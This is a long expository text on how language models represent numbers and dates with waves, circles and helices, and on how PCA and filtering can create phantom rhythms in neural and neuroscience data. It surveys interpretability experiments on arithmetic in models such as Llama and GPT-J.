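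Finding the same waves in two brains or two networks is also weak evidence that they work in the same way, because very different data can have similar principal components. In their commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording point out that researchers have long known that the principal components of photographs are Fourier waves, because nearby points in an image tend to have similar brightness. They also cite evidence that a more specialised method, designed to find rotations in neural activity and often used on the motor cortex, can find rotations where there are none.

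### Telling a phantom from a rhythm

Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. Cross-validation checks whether a pattern found in one part of the data also appears in the rest, and phantom oscillations pass this check because both parts are equally smooth. Shuffling the time points is also a poor control because it destroys the smoothness along with any rhythm. A suitable null model would keep the smoothness and the shifts but contain no rhythm.

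*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability paper on networks that learn nuclear physics, describes the typical phantom as a series of components, each with its own frequency, in which lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper uses this description to check its own results. In a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, the embeddings of proton numbers separate even from odd along the first two principal components. An even–odd split is the fastest possible wave on the whole numbers, so smoothness would make it the weakest component. In the ring with halving similarity, the alternating pattern holds only 4% of the variance.

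The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied doesn't fit the description either, because its lowest key frequency was 14. Smoothness along the number line would have favoured frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

This check can rule out smoothness as the cause, but not every statistical cause. A similarity rule on a ring can make any frequency strong. For example, if items resembled each other only when they were an even number of steps apart, the alternating wave would be among the strongest. The peaks in number embeddings are also fast waves, and they can come from word counts alone.

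### The circle of months and the line of years

In language models, the relevant similarity comes from the words that occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, develop the theory for simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur close to each other. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding both within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. Earlier work had shown that the learned vectors depend on the table

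$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry in the table is positive if two words occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The principal components of the word vectors are the table's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the ratio P_ij/(P_iP_j) depends only on the distance between two words along some scale. For months, this means that January and February are as strongly associated as November and December. The table for the 12 months is then circulant, and its leading eigenvectors are waves around the calendar. In counts from real text, the association between months, and between years, falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

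This gives a prediction for the size of each wave. Let positions along the calendar run from −1 to 1, and let σ be the distance over which the attraction falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. For a large number of equally spaced words, the wave with n cycles has amplitude

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},\qquad k_n=\pi n.$$

In the ring of 12 where similarity halves with each step, σ is 0.24. The formula then gives a second wave 69% as large as the first, close to the 70% from the exact eigenvalues in the table above. Because the amplitudes fall with n, a plot of the two leading components shows a circle, and the finer waves appear only in later components.

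Years lie on a line instead of a ring. The formula for the amplitudes stays the same, but the waves no longer complete whole cycles. For odd n, the values of k_n satisfy

$$k_n=\frac{(n+1)\pi}{2}-\arctan(\sigma k_n),$$

and a similar condition holds for even n. With σ = 1, the slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle from the first year to the last. As σ grows, it approaches half a cycle and the amplitudes become proportional to 1/n, exactly as in the random walk. Other researchers had noticed that language models arrange years and numbers along a curved line with ripples. In this account, the slowest waves produce the overall curve and the faster ones the ripples.

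Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with activations inside a large language model, and found close agreement in both. The vectors for years followed the predicted Lissajous curves. The theory also worked reasonably well for a map of US states. They assumed that the attraction between two states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states are unevenly spaced. The resulting components varied slowly across the country, much like those of word vectors and language models.

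The theory also explains why linear probes can easily recover dates and places. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves with more waves. For a ring with many items, the squared error is at most about 6% of the variance if the probe can use the leading 21 components. A probe that reads the year from a model's activations may therefore be using a structure that comes from word counts, and it can succeed even if the model does nothing further with dates.

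### Why the circle survives without its own data

The circle of months does not seem to come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted the entries for pairs of months from a table covering 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, then computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from what remained. They left out May, which is also a common verb. The other months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the similarities between their new vectors came close to the deleted entries.

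Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. In a simplified model, each seasonal word is most common at one time of year and becomes rarer on either side. If words occur independently at any given time of year, how strongly any two are associated depends only on the distance between their peak times. The whole table of seasonal words, in which the months are only 12 of the rows, is then circulant.

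The matrix's leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the pairs of months changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. It would matter if the word vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, because they would then reproduce every entry, including the deleted ones. Vectors of 1,000 dimensions can capture only the strongest patterns, including the cycle of the seasons.

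Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation with small tables containing the months and a few other words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This makes it unlikely that the circle comes from lists such as "January, February, March". It also suggests that removing a circle from a model by filtering its training text would be difficult, because the evidence for the circle is spread over much of the vocabulary.

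The proofs cover word-embedding methods, but the match with language models has only been observed, not proved. The theory also leaves out how language models adjust their vectors to the context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in later layers than in earlier ones. Word counts alone cannot explain that improvement, because the model has to use the prompt to produce it.

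### From the calendar to chords and stars

Every position can also be equivalent in arrangements other than rings and lines. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of operations that move the items around without changing their pattern of co-occurrence. For the months, each operation moves every month forward by the same number of places. For other groups, different patterns take the place of sine waves.

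They first repeated the test on months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia text. A rule that depends only on the distance between months explained 87% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. Across the first four principal components, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the month labels reduced this to 0.35. These four components contain the circle and the two-cycle wave that bends it into a saddle, which researchers have nicknamed the "Pringle".

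Storan and colleagues ran the new test on music, counting which of the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing a piece moves every chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion turns the scale upside down, which swaps major and minor chords. A table with both symmetries explained 82% of the variation in the counts. Given these symmetries, the theory predicts that the major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles, and the chord vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

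The chords formed the same shape in ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This is weaker evidence for a statistical cause because the prediction came from similarities between ChordBERT's own activations rather than from counts in its training data. The researchers also chose a layer where the symmetric patterns were strong. The result shows that the model's chord vectors share the symmetry, but not where it came from.

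Their third case concerns stars and other objects in the sky, whose representations other researchers had found arranged on a sphere inside language models. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the predicted patterns are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere. These come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, and Storan and colleagues found these groups in five of seven language models. Vectors computed from four old astronomy books, chosen as guides to the stars, placed objects near their true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55. The match is rough, but about as good as the theory predicts for so little text.

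### True circles and misleading waves

Phantom oscillations and the circle of months come from the same mathematics, but they support different conclusions. If a neuroscientist finds a phantom component and reports that the neurons oscillate, the report is false, because the component correctly summarizes the covariances but does not describe a process in time.

Models do place the months on a circle. January's vector is about as close to December's as to February's, which anyone can check by comparing the vectors directly, without principal components. The circle has a statistical cause, as does almost everything else a model learns from text.

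The model's vectors for years lie on a curved, rippled line whose components look like waves. The faster waves describe how the line bends, just as the harmonics of a shifted bell curve describe differences in timing. It would be wrong to conclude from these waves that the model treats history as periodic or has a separate feature for each frequency.

None of this shows that a network calculates with the circle. Word2vec produces the same circle just by adjusting its vectors to reflect which words occur together. A linear probe can read the time of year from those vectors, even though word2vec does no calendar arithmetic. A language model could learn the circle from the same statistics, whether or not it then uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that models do use such shapes, for instance to add months or to decide where to break a line of text, but evidence of such use has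 to come from experiments on the later layers.

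## Does a language model compute with the waves and circles it contains?

Researchers test whether a model uses its waves and circles by changing them and checking whether the model's answers change as predicted. The first experiments of this kind, from 2024 and early 2025, suggested that language models add numbers with waves and do calendar arithmetic with circles. Later work on one model supported much of the claim about waves, but found that the model does calendar arithmetic without adding on the calendar's circle.

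### Filtering waves out of the scores

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers, each up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. Every attention and MLP layer contributes to the score of each possible answer from 0 to 520, and the researchers computed the spectrum of each layer's contributions across these answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and most MLP layers favoured numbers close to the correct answer, 108.

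A long wave can indicate the right region but not the exact number. A wave with a period of 520 loses less than 0.01% of its height one step from its crest, while a wave with a period of 2 drops from its highest point to its lowest. Waves of different lengths can therefore identify a number together. In this example, the five strongest were enough to identify 108.

To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues made the smallest change to each layer's output that removed all waves in a chosen band from the layer's direct contribution to the scores. They separated short waves from long ones at a period of about 10.4, so periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 count as short. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

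| | Removed from attention | Removed from MLPs | Removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its remainders. The division is not strict, because the MLPs evidently supply some of the same information as attention. Removing the MLPs' short waves lowers accuracy by less than two points if attention keeps its own, but by about 50 points if attention's are gone too.

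The model's errors seem to fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than the accuracies in the table, which show how much the model depends on each band in each kind of layer. Without long waves in the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, and without short waves in attention they were off by less than 6. The strongest short waves have periods of about 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, all of which repeat every ten numbers. Numbers ten apart therefore get similar scores once the long waves are gone, so errors in multiples of ten add little to what the spectrum already showed.

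Pretrained number embeddings also help a model learn addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random starting weights, it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretrained embeddings contain more than waves, so this experiment doesn't show whether the waves caused the improvement.

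### Moving a day around its circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ran the first interventions on circles of weekdays and months. They used questions such as what day is two days from Monday, or what month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 also has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model can do the arithmetic.

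In the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle, using the five strongest principal components. They moved that point to the position of another day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, it should answer as if the question had named the other day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the other day.

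A probe that uses five directions can arrange seven days in a circle fairly easily, so a second version of the test is more convincing. Engels and colleagues had also found the weekday circle with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped similar directions without using the calendar questions, and one group formed a plane in which the days lay in a circle. When they intervened in that plane at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.0 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.6 for the probe. The layer 8 plane still worked at layer 6 (2.3), but the layer 8 probe had no effect there.

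Engels and colleagues also placed the activation at points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. In a separate test, "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not how they add two days to it. A model could move the position two sevenths of the way around the circle, or it could use the position only to identify the starting day and then do the addition in some other form.

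### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without further training, the models correctly answered 81%, 77% and 98% of sums of numbers from 0 to 99, respectively. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix.

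They tested the fit by patching. They changed the first number in a sum and, as GPT-J processed the new sum, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for the original number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer, and compared the helix with other descriptions of similar size.

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
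| The whole original activation | 8.34 |
| Helix (a line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial has as many adjustable terms as the helix, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect. Deleting the helix's directions reduced the model's performance about as much as deleting the whole activation. However, the fit is specific to certain tasks. The principal components did better than the helix for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving "x − a = 0".

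Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the answer. They also described the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons, 1% of the total, as waves in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and fixed all other neurons at their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

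They call this the Clock algorithm, after the angle-addition method in small networks. The evidence doesn't fully support the name, because they could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm also ends up with waves in a + b. The experiments support the claim that the models use periodic codes for the inputs and the sum, but don't show how the models get from the inputs to the sum.

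### What is six months after August?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not use the obvious method of starting at August and going half way round the circle of months.

The test questions covered months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with ordinary sums. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. Most of its mistakes came when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle, as in "two months after December".

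#### Finding where the sum appears

The researchers first had to locate the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer inside the network. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries a particular quantity. If the columns of R are these directions, the method combines the activation h_o from one prompt with the activation h_c from another:

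$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o)$$

This keeps everything in h_o except its components along the chosen directions, which now come from h_c. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the swap produces the expected answer. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. The researchers then tested the directions on new pairs of prompts.

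At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either the starting point or the step succeeded over 95% of the time in all three calendar tasks. After that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work almost perfectly. The MLP had apparently combined the two inputs. Ordinary addition showed much the same pattern, although it has no cycle.

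A probe found the months' circle at the word "August" in every part of the network. At the last token, it didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

#### Swapping answers between sums and months

A probe that finds no circle for the answer may have missed one, so Feucht and colleagues directly tested their alternative, that the model represents the unfinished answer as an ordinary number. They copied the answer's components from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. If the alternative is right, later layers should convert 14 to February, and they did. At layer 18, the transfers produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers comparable month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

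The researchers also made transfers in the other direction. When they copied the answer's components from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6). It never answered with a month. Calendar questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but the model gave different numbers after the two transfers. A position on a circle of twelve months could not preserve this difference. The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the transfer leaves the hundreds digit undetermined because the model never needs to represent it in calendar questions.

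The same method showed the cause of some of the model's mistakes. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the model answered month questions incorrectly, transferring the components to an ordinary addition problem still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

#### Steering with waves from ordinary sums

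The model represents the intermediate number 14 in a periodic code. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes only on ordinary sums, to recover the cosine and sine of the total for every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they showed circles with the same base-10 periods, although months, weekdays and hours repeat in cycles of 12, 7 and 24.

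The researchers then used these probes to change the total, which is 7 for "four months after March". When they turned the activation to the angle for 6 on each relevant circle, the model's answer changed from July to June. This worked across all the tasks. The probes had never been trained on calendar questions, so they could not have picked up a pattern specific to months.

However, the researchers had to make each circle ten times its natural size to steer the model. At normal strength, these waves may be too weak to override other information about the answer in the network. Levy and Geva had also made their edits to digits much stronger than the natural signal.

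#### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions carrying the total. Using only this criterion, they found 28 neurons for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. All 28 were periodic, although the search did not look for periodic activity. They included all the neurons found for months and weekdays, and all but one of those found for hours.

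When the researchers set these neurons to zero, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, it fell only to 86%. Most of the additional errors in the second experiment came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from the 28 neurons, but they need the rest of the network, which both experiments left intact, to add.

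Each neuron in this model passes one weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth variant of ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so it can combine two numbers directly. In one period-5 neuron, for example, the first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor for each number like this. In ordinary sums, both factors respond to both numbers.

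The neurons of one period jointly produce an angle. Each neuron's output weights form a fixed arrow in the plane of its circle, and its activation determines how far it pushes along that arrow, or in the opposite direction if the activation is negative. In an idealised version, N neurons (at least three) have arrows at evenly spaced angles ψᵢ, and each activation is the cosine of the difference between ψᵢ and the correct angle θ. The pushes then add up to an arrow at exactly θ:

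$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\theta-\psi_i)\,(\cos\psi_i,\ \sin\psi_i)=\frac{N}{2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

In "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22. On the circle of period 10, 22 lies two tenths of a turn from the start, at 72 degrees. Three neurons with arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can produce this angle with activations of 0.31, 0.67 and −0.98, because the arrows multiplied by these activations add up to an arrow at 72 degrees. The real neurons are less regular, but Feucht and colleagues found that they add up in the same way to an angle that encodes the total.

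The other periods narrow the answer down. The circle of period 20 separates 22 from 12, and longer periods separate 22 from 2 and 42. Two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd totals from even ones. When the researchers switched off only these two neurons, the model gave more probability to the answers on either side of the right one.

#### What the circle of months does

Llama therefore did the addition in other Fourier features, not in its visible circle of months. It would have been wrong to infer modular addition from the circle, or to conclude from the circle's origin in word statistics that the model doesn't calculate with waves at all.

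This result is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the name of the day or month and therefore the input to the sum. The model can use the circle to identify the month in the question even if the addition happens elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model later converts 14 into February, so the circle in the late layers may contribute to that step.

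They studied only one model, and only questions that require counting forwards from a given date. The model might use other mechanisms for "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September?". Mistral 7B might also work differently, because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits.

There is evidence that the result doesn't carry over unchanged to other models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of search to find directions that control the answers to sums in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model from Google. It then ranked the directions by how closely they matched Fourier waves. The top 11 accounted for about 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. Steering with waves made the intended number the most likely answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is close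 to chance.

The comparison has weak points. The 11 directions made up most of Llama's set of 16 but only half of Gemma's set of 22, and even in Llama they matched the waves only loosely. Gemma also writes its answers one digit at a time, which may lead it to encode numbers differently. But the failed steering is hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models add with a few clean circles.

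### Structure that the model ignores

Even within a single activation, a model may use one orderly pattern and not another. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models unfinished sentences about the dates of an event. One sentence places a conference between January 13 and March 13, then equates this interval with one that starts on May 13 and ends in a month the model has to supply. To do so, the model must find the gap between the first two months and add it to the third.

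The researchers varied all three months independently and separated the last token's activation into parts. For each pair of months, one part captures their joint effect, beyond what each month contributes alone. A Fourier transform over the months showed that each pair's part depended strongly on the difference between its two months. Of these three differences, the task requires only the one between the first and second months.

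Deleting the part for that pair around layers 15 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced accuracy. Deleting the parts for the other two pairs had little effect in any layer. In control experiments, the same kind of order appeared when the months occurred together in a prompt with no task that required that order. From layer 18, the model depended on a part that combines all three months. The pattern held in seven models from four families.

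A smaller example shows that information can be readable in a model's activations without the model using it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-layer transformers from scratch to find a digit of a number N in base B. The input D gives the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, drops the fraction and takes the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.94, which becomes 15 when the fraction is dropped. The remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is 15, so the answer is 15.

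The networks got 99.8% of new combinations right, and linear probes recovered the steps of the textbook method from their activations. At the token for D, a probe explained 96% of the variance in the quotient N/B^D. The network seemed to compute the quotient there and pass it to the positions that write the answer.

Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing only what the answer positions read from the D token with the corresponding information from a second problem. If this route carried the quotient, changing N or B in the second problem should have affected the answer, but it never did. When the second problem differed only in D, the network gave that problem's answer 99.8% of the time. The route therefore carried the digit position, even though the quotient was readable at the D token.

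These are small networks trained on one task, and the readable quantities are not waves. The experiment also covers only one route, and the network might compute a quotient later, at the positions where it writes the answer. A wider search found that N, B and D reach those positions by mostly separate routes. Another weakness is that the probes recovered some of the intermediate values almost as well from networks with random starting weights as from the trained ones.

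### A curve that the model does rotate

In line breaking, by contrast, a model does appear to calculate by manipulating the curve that researchers can see. When text has a fixed line width, the model must predict a line break if the next word will not fit. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to track how many characters each token adds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

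The model represents the number of characters so far on the line as a position along a rippled curve, which occupies only a few dimensions of the residual stream. The ripples alone would be weak evidence that the model computes with the curve, since language models also place years along rippled curves. Stronger evidence comes from the attention heads that process the curve. A head selects which earlier tokens to read from by comparing vectors after multiplying them by its weights. The weights of these heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width.

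If the rotation lines up a count of 75 with a width of 80, the head responds most strongly when five characters remain. Heads with different rotations respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. The model compares this estimate with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the activations, so the shape of the curve isn't the only evidence for it.

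The operation resembles addition with waves because a fixed rotation corresponds to a fixed change in the number, although nothing in this task repeats with a fixed period and the curve is not a closed circle. A follow-up project, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, used the same kind of text with openly available models and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

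### Waves or a bag of rules?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe arithmetic in language models without reference to waves. They argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

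For each arithmetic operation in Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. The researchers compared the activity of these neurons with rules they had identified by inspecting many examples. One neuron, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

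To test the rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other prompts. They also switched off, for each prompt, a set of neurons whose rules applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero.

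A single neuron can often be described equally well by a rule or by waves. A rule such as "the sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5" is exactly a constant plus waves of periods 5 and 2.5. A range such as 150 to 180 resembles one crest of a long wave. Feucht and colleagues cite the earlier work when they group the 28 neurons they found, most of which would count as remainder rules in this scheme.

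A bag of rules and an algorithm can both work by adding up many small preferences, so this doesn't distinguish them either. In the small modular addition networks, each neuron also favours only some answers, and the right answer gets the highest total because the neurons' phases are coordinated. The disagreement is about whether the neurons in a language model are coordinated in a similar way.

The evidence for such coordination is strongest for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane, neurons with different periods write at right angles to each other, and a researcher can change the model's total by setting a few angles. If the neurons were only a collection of unrelated rules, there would be no reason to expect any of this. Nikankin and colleagues tested which neurons matter for which prompts, but not whether the neurons' outputs combine into angles.

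Their description covers four operations and 16 layers, though, whereas the 28 neurons belong to one layer and mainly explain addition. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so a shared addition mechanism would not explain the rest of arithmetic. They accept that models use Fourier features but consider these only part of the mechanism. The wave formulas for GPT-J's neurons preserved about three quarters of the performance, so some of the neurons' activity may not follow those waves.

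The neurons also match the rules only loosely. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if at least 60% of the relevant prompts overlapped, and many neurons didn't respond to some prompts their rule covered. When Llama 3 8B made a mistake, it still had applicable rules, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. An imprecise adder built from waves would fail in the same way, so we can't use these errors to choose between the two accounts.

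For addition, periodic neurons and remainder rules are probably two descriptions of largely the same thing, though the wave account also describes how the neurons work together. For multiplication and division, nobody has shown a comparable set of angles in these models, and the bag of rules remains the more complete description.

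## How did neuroscience come to see rhythms that were not there?

Neuroscientists have looked for rhythms in brain recordings for about a century, and more than once the rhythms they found came from their own methods. Interpretability researchers now apply many of the same methods to neural networks and can make the same mistakes.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons. A local field potential, recorded inside the brain, mostly reflects the tissue around the electrode's tip. Some rhythms in these recordings are visible without any analysis. In the 1920s Hans Berger, who made the first human EEGs, saw waves of about ten cycles per second (10 Hz) that grew when people closed their eyes, and called them alpha waves. He called the faster, smaller waves beta waves (now about 13 to 30 Hz), and other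 researchers later named further bands, such as theta (about 4 to 8 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz). The bands came into common use because laboratories could use them to compare species, electrodes and tasks without knowing which cells produced the signal. Any irregular signal has some power in every band, but the bands encouraged researchers to treat that power as the strength of a rhythm. De Cheveigné and Nelken (2019), in *Filters*, also note that researchers don't fully agree on where the bands begin and end.

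### How a filter makes a wave

To study one band, researchers usually apply a band-pass filter, which keeps the frequencies in that band and weakens the rest. A digital filter computes each output value as a weighted sum of several input values:

$$y(t)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}h(n)\,x(t-n)$$

Here x is the recording, y is the filtered version and the h(n) are the weights. If the recording contains only a single spike, the output is the list of weights, spread over N + 1 moments. MNE-Python's *Background information on filtering*, part of the manual for a package that analyses brain recordings, gives the general rule that the sharper something is in frequency, the broader it is in time.

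This matters for the study of ripples, brief bursts of fast waves in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on. In rodents, ripples have frequencies of about 110 to 180 Hz, and researchers often search for them with a filter that passes 120 to 160 Hz. Suppose the recording contains no ripple, only one very short spike at time 0. A spike is a sum of waves of all frequencies, equally strong and all with a crest at time 0. An ideal filter keeps those from 120 to 160 Hz, which add up to

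$$\int_{120}^{160}\cos(2\pi ft)\,df = 40\cdot\frac{\sin(40\pi t)}{40\pi t}\cdot\cos(2\pi\cdot 140\,t).$$

The cosine on the right is a 140 Hz wave, and the fraction makes it swell and fade. The wave stays above 64% of its full height for 1/40 of a second, where 40 is the filter's width in hertz. That is 25 milliseconds, or three and a half cycles. A filter that passed only 135 to 145 Hz would turn the same spike into a wave of 14 cycles.

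*A consensus statement on detection of hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (Liu, Henin and colleagues, 2022) warns that filtering can make a sharp spike in a recording look like a ripple. Electrical equipment and neurons close to the electrode can both produce such spikes. A true ripple also contains action potentials, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, but they arrive rhythmically. After filtering, an irregular burst of these pulses is hard to tell from a ripple. The statement suggests ignoring candidates shorter than about 10 milliseconds, which may remove some brief artefacts. But the filter's response to a spike lasts about 25 milliseconds, so a large enough spike can still pass if researchers measure the duration after filtering.

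Groups also set very different thresholds. Some count a ripple when power rises two standard deviations above the background, while others require seven. Published rates range from 0.01 to more than 10 ripples per second. One group counted 1.9 ripples per minute in waking recordings when it also required a sharp wave, the slower deflection that accompanies a true ripple. Another group, which did not require a sharp wave, counted 10 to 40 per minute.

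Ripples are real. In rodents, researchers can place electrodes in several layers of the hippocampus and record the sharp wave in one layer and the ripple in another. This helps distinguish ripples from most artefacts, which appear at all electrodes at once. Human patients have fewer electrodes, and doctors place them for medical reasons, so researchers often don't know which layer they are recording from. Liu and colleagues therefore leave open whether some reported human ripples are a different kind of fast activity.

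The same thing happens at lower frequencies. De Cheveigné and Nelken passed a short 10 Hz wave and two pairs of isolated spikes through an 8–11 Hz filter, and found that the output for the spikes looked, if anything, more rhythmic than the output for the wave. They also describe a 2008 study in which Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues showed that tiny eye movements could be mistaken for gamma activity in the brain. Each movement produces an electrical transient lasting a few tens of milliseconds, so gamma power differs between experimental conditions if people make more of these movements in one than in the other.

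Filters can also create false responses that are not rhythms. High-pass filters remove slow drift, but they turn a lasting change in voltage into a series of positive and negative peaks. In 2015 Darren Tanner and colleagues showed this in EEGs of people processing sentences with mistakes. In the unfiltered data, grammatical errors produced a late positive wave. When the researchers removed frequencies below 0.3 Hz or a higher cutoff, a negative wave appeared before it, where a word with an odd meaning normally produces one. Anyone who saw only the filtered data could have concluded that the grammatical errors had also disrupted the processing of meaning.

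Many researchers run a filter forwards and then backwards over the data, which cancels the filter's delay. The output at each moment then depends on both earlier and later input. De Cheveigné and Nelken describe a researcher who finds that the phase of the alpha wave just before a stimulus predicts whether a person will detect it. If the analysis window extends past the stimulus, this "earlier" phase contains part of the brain's response, and the prediction may be trivial.

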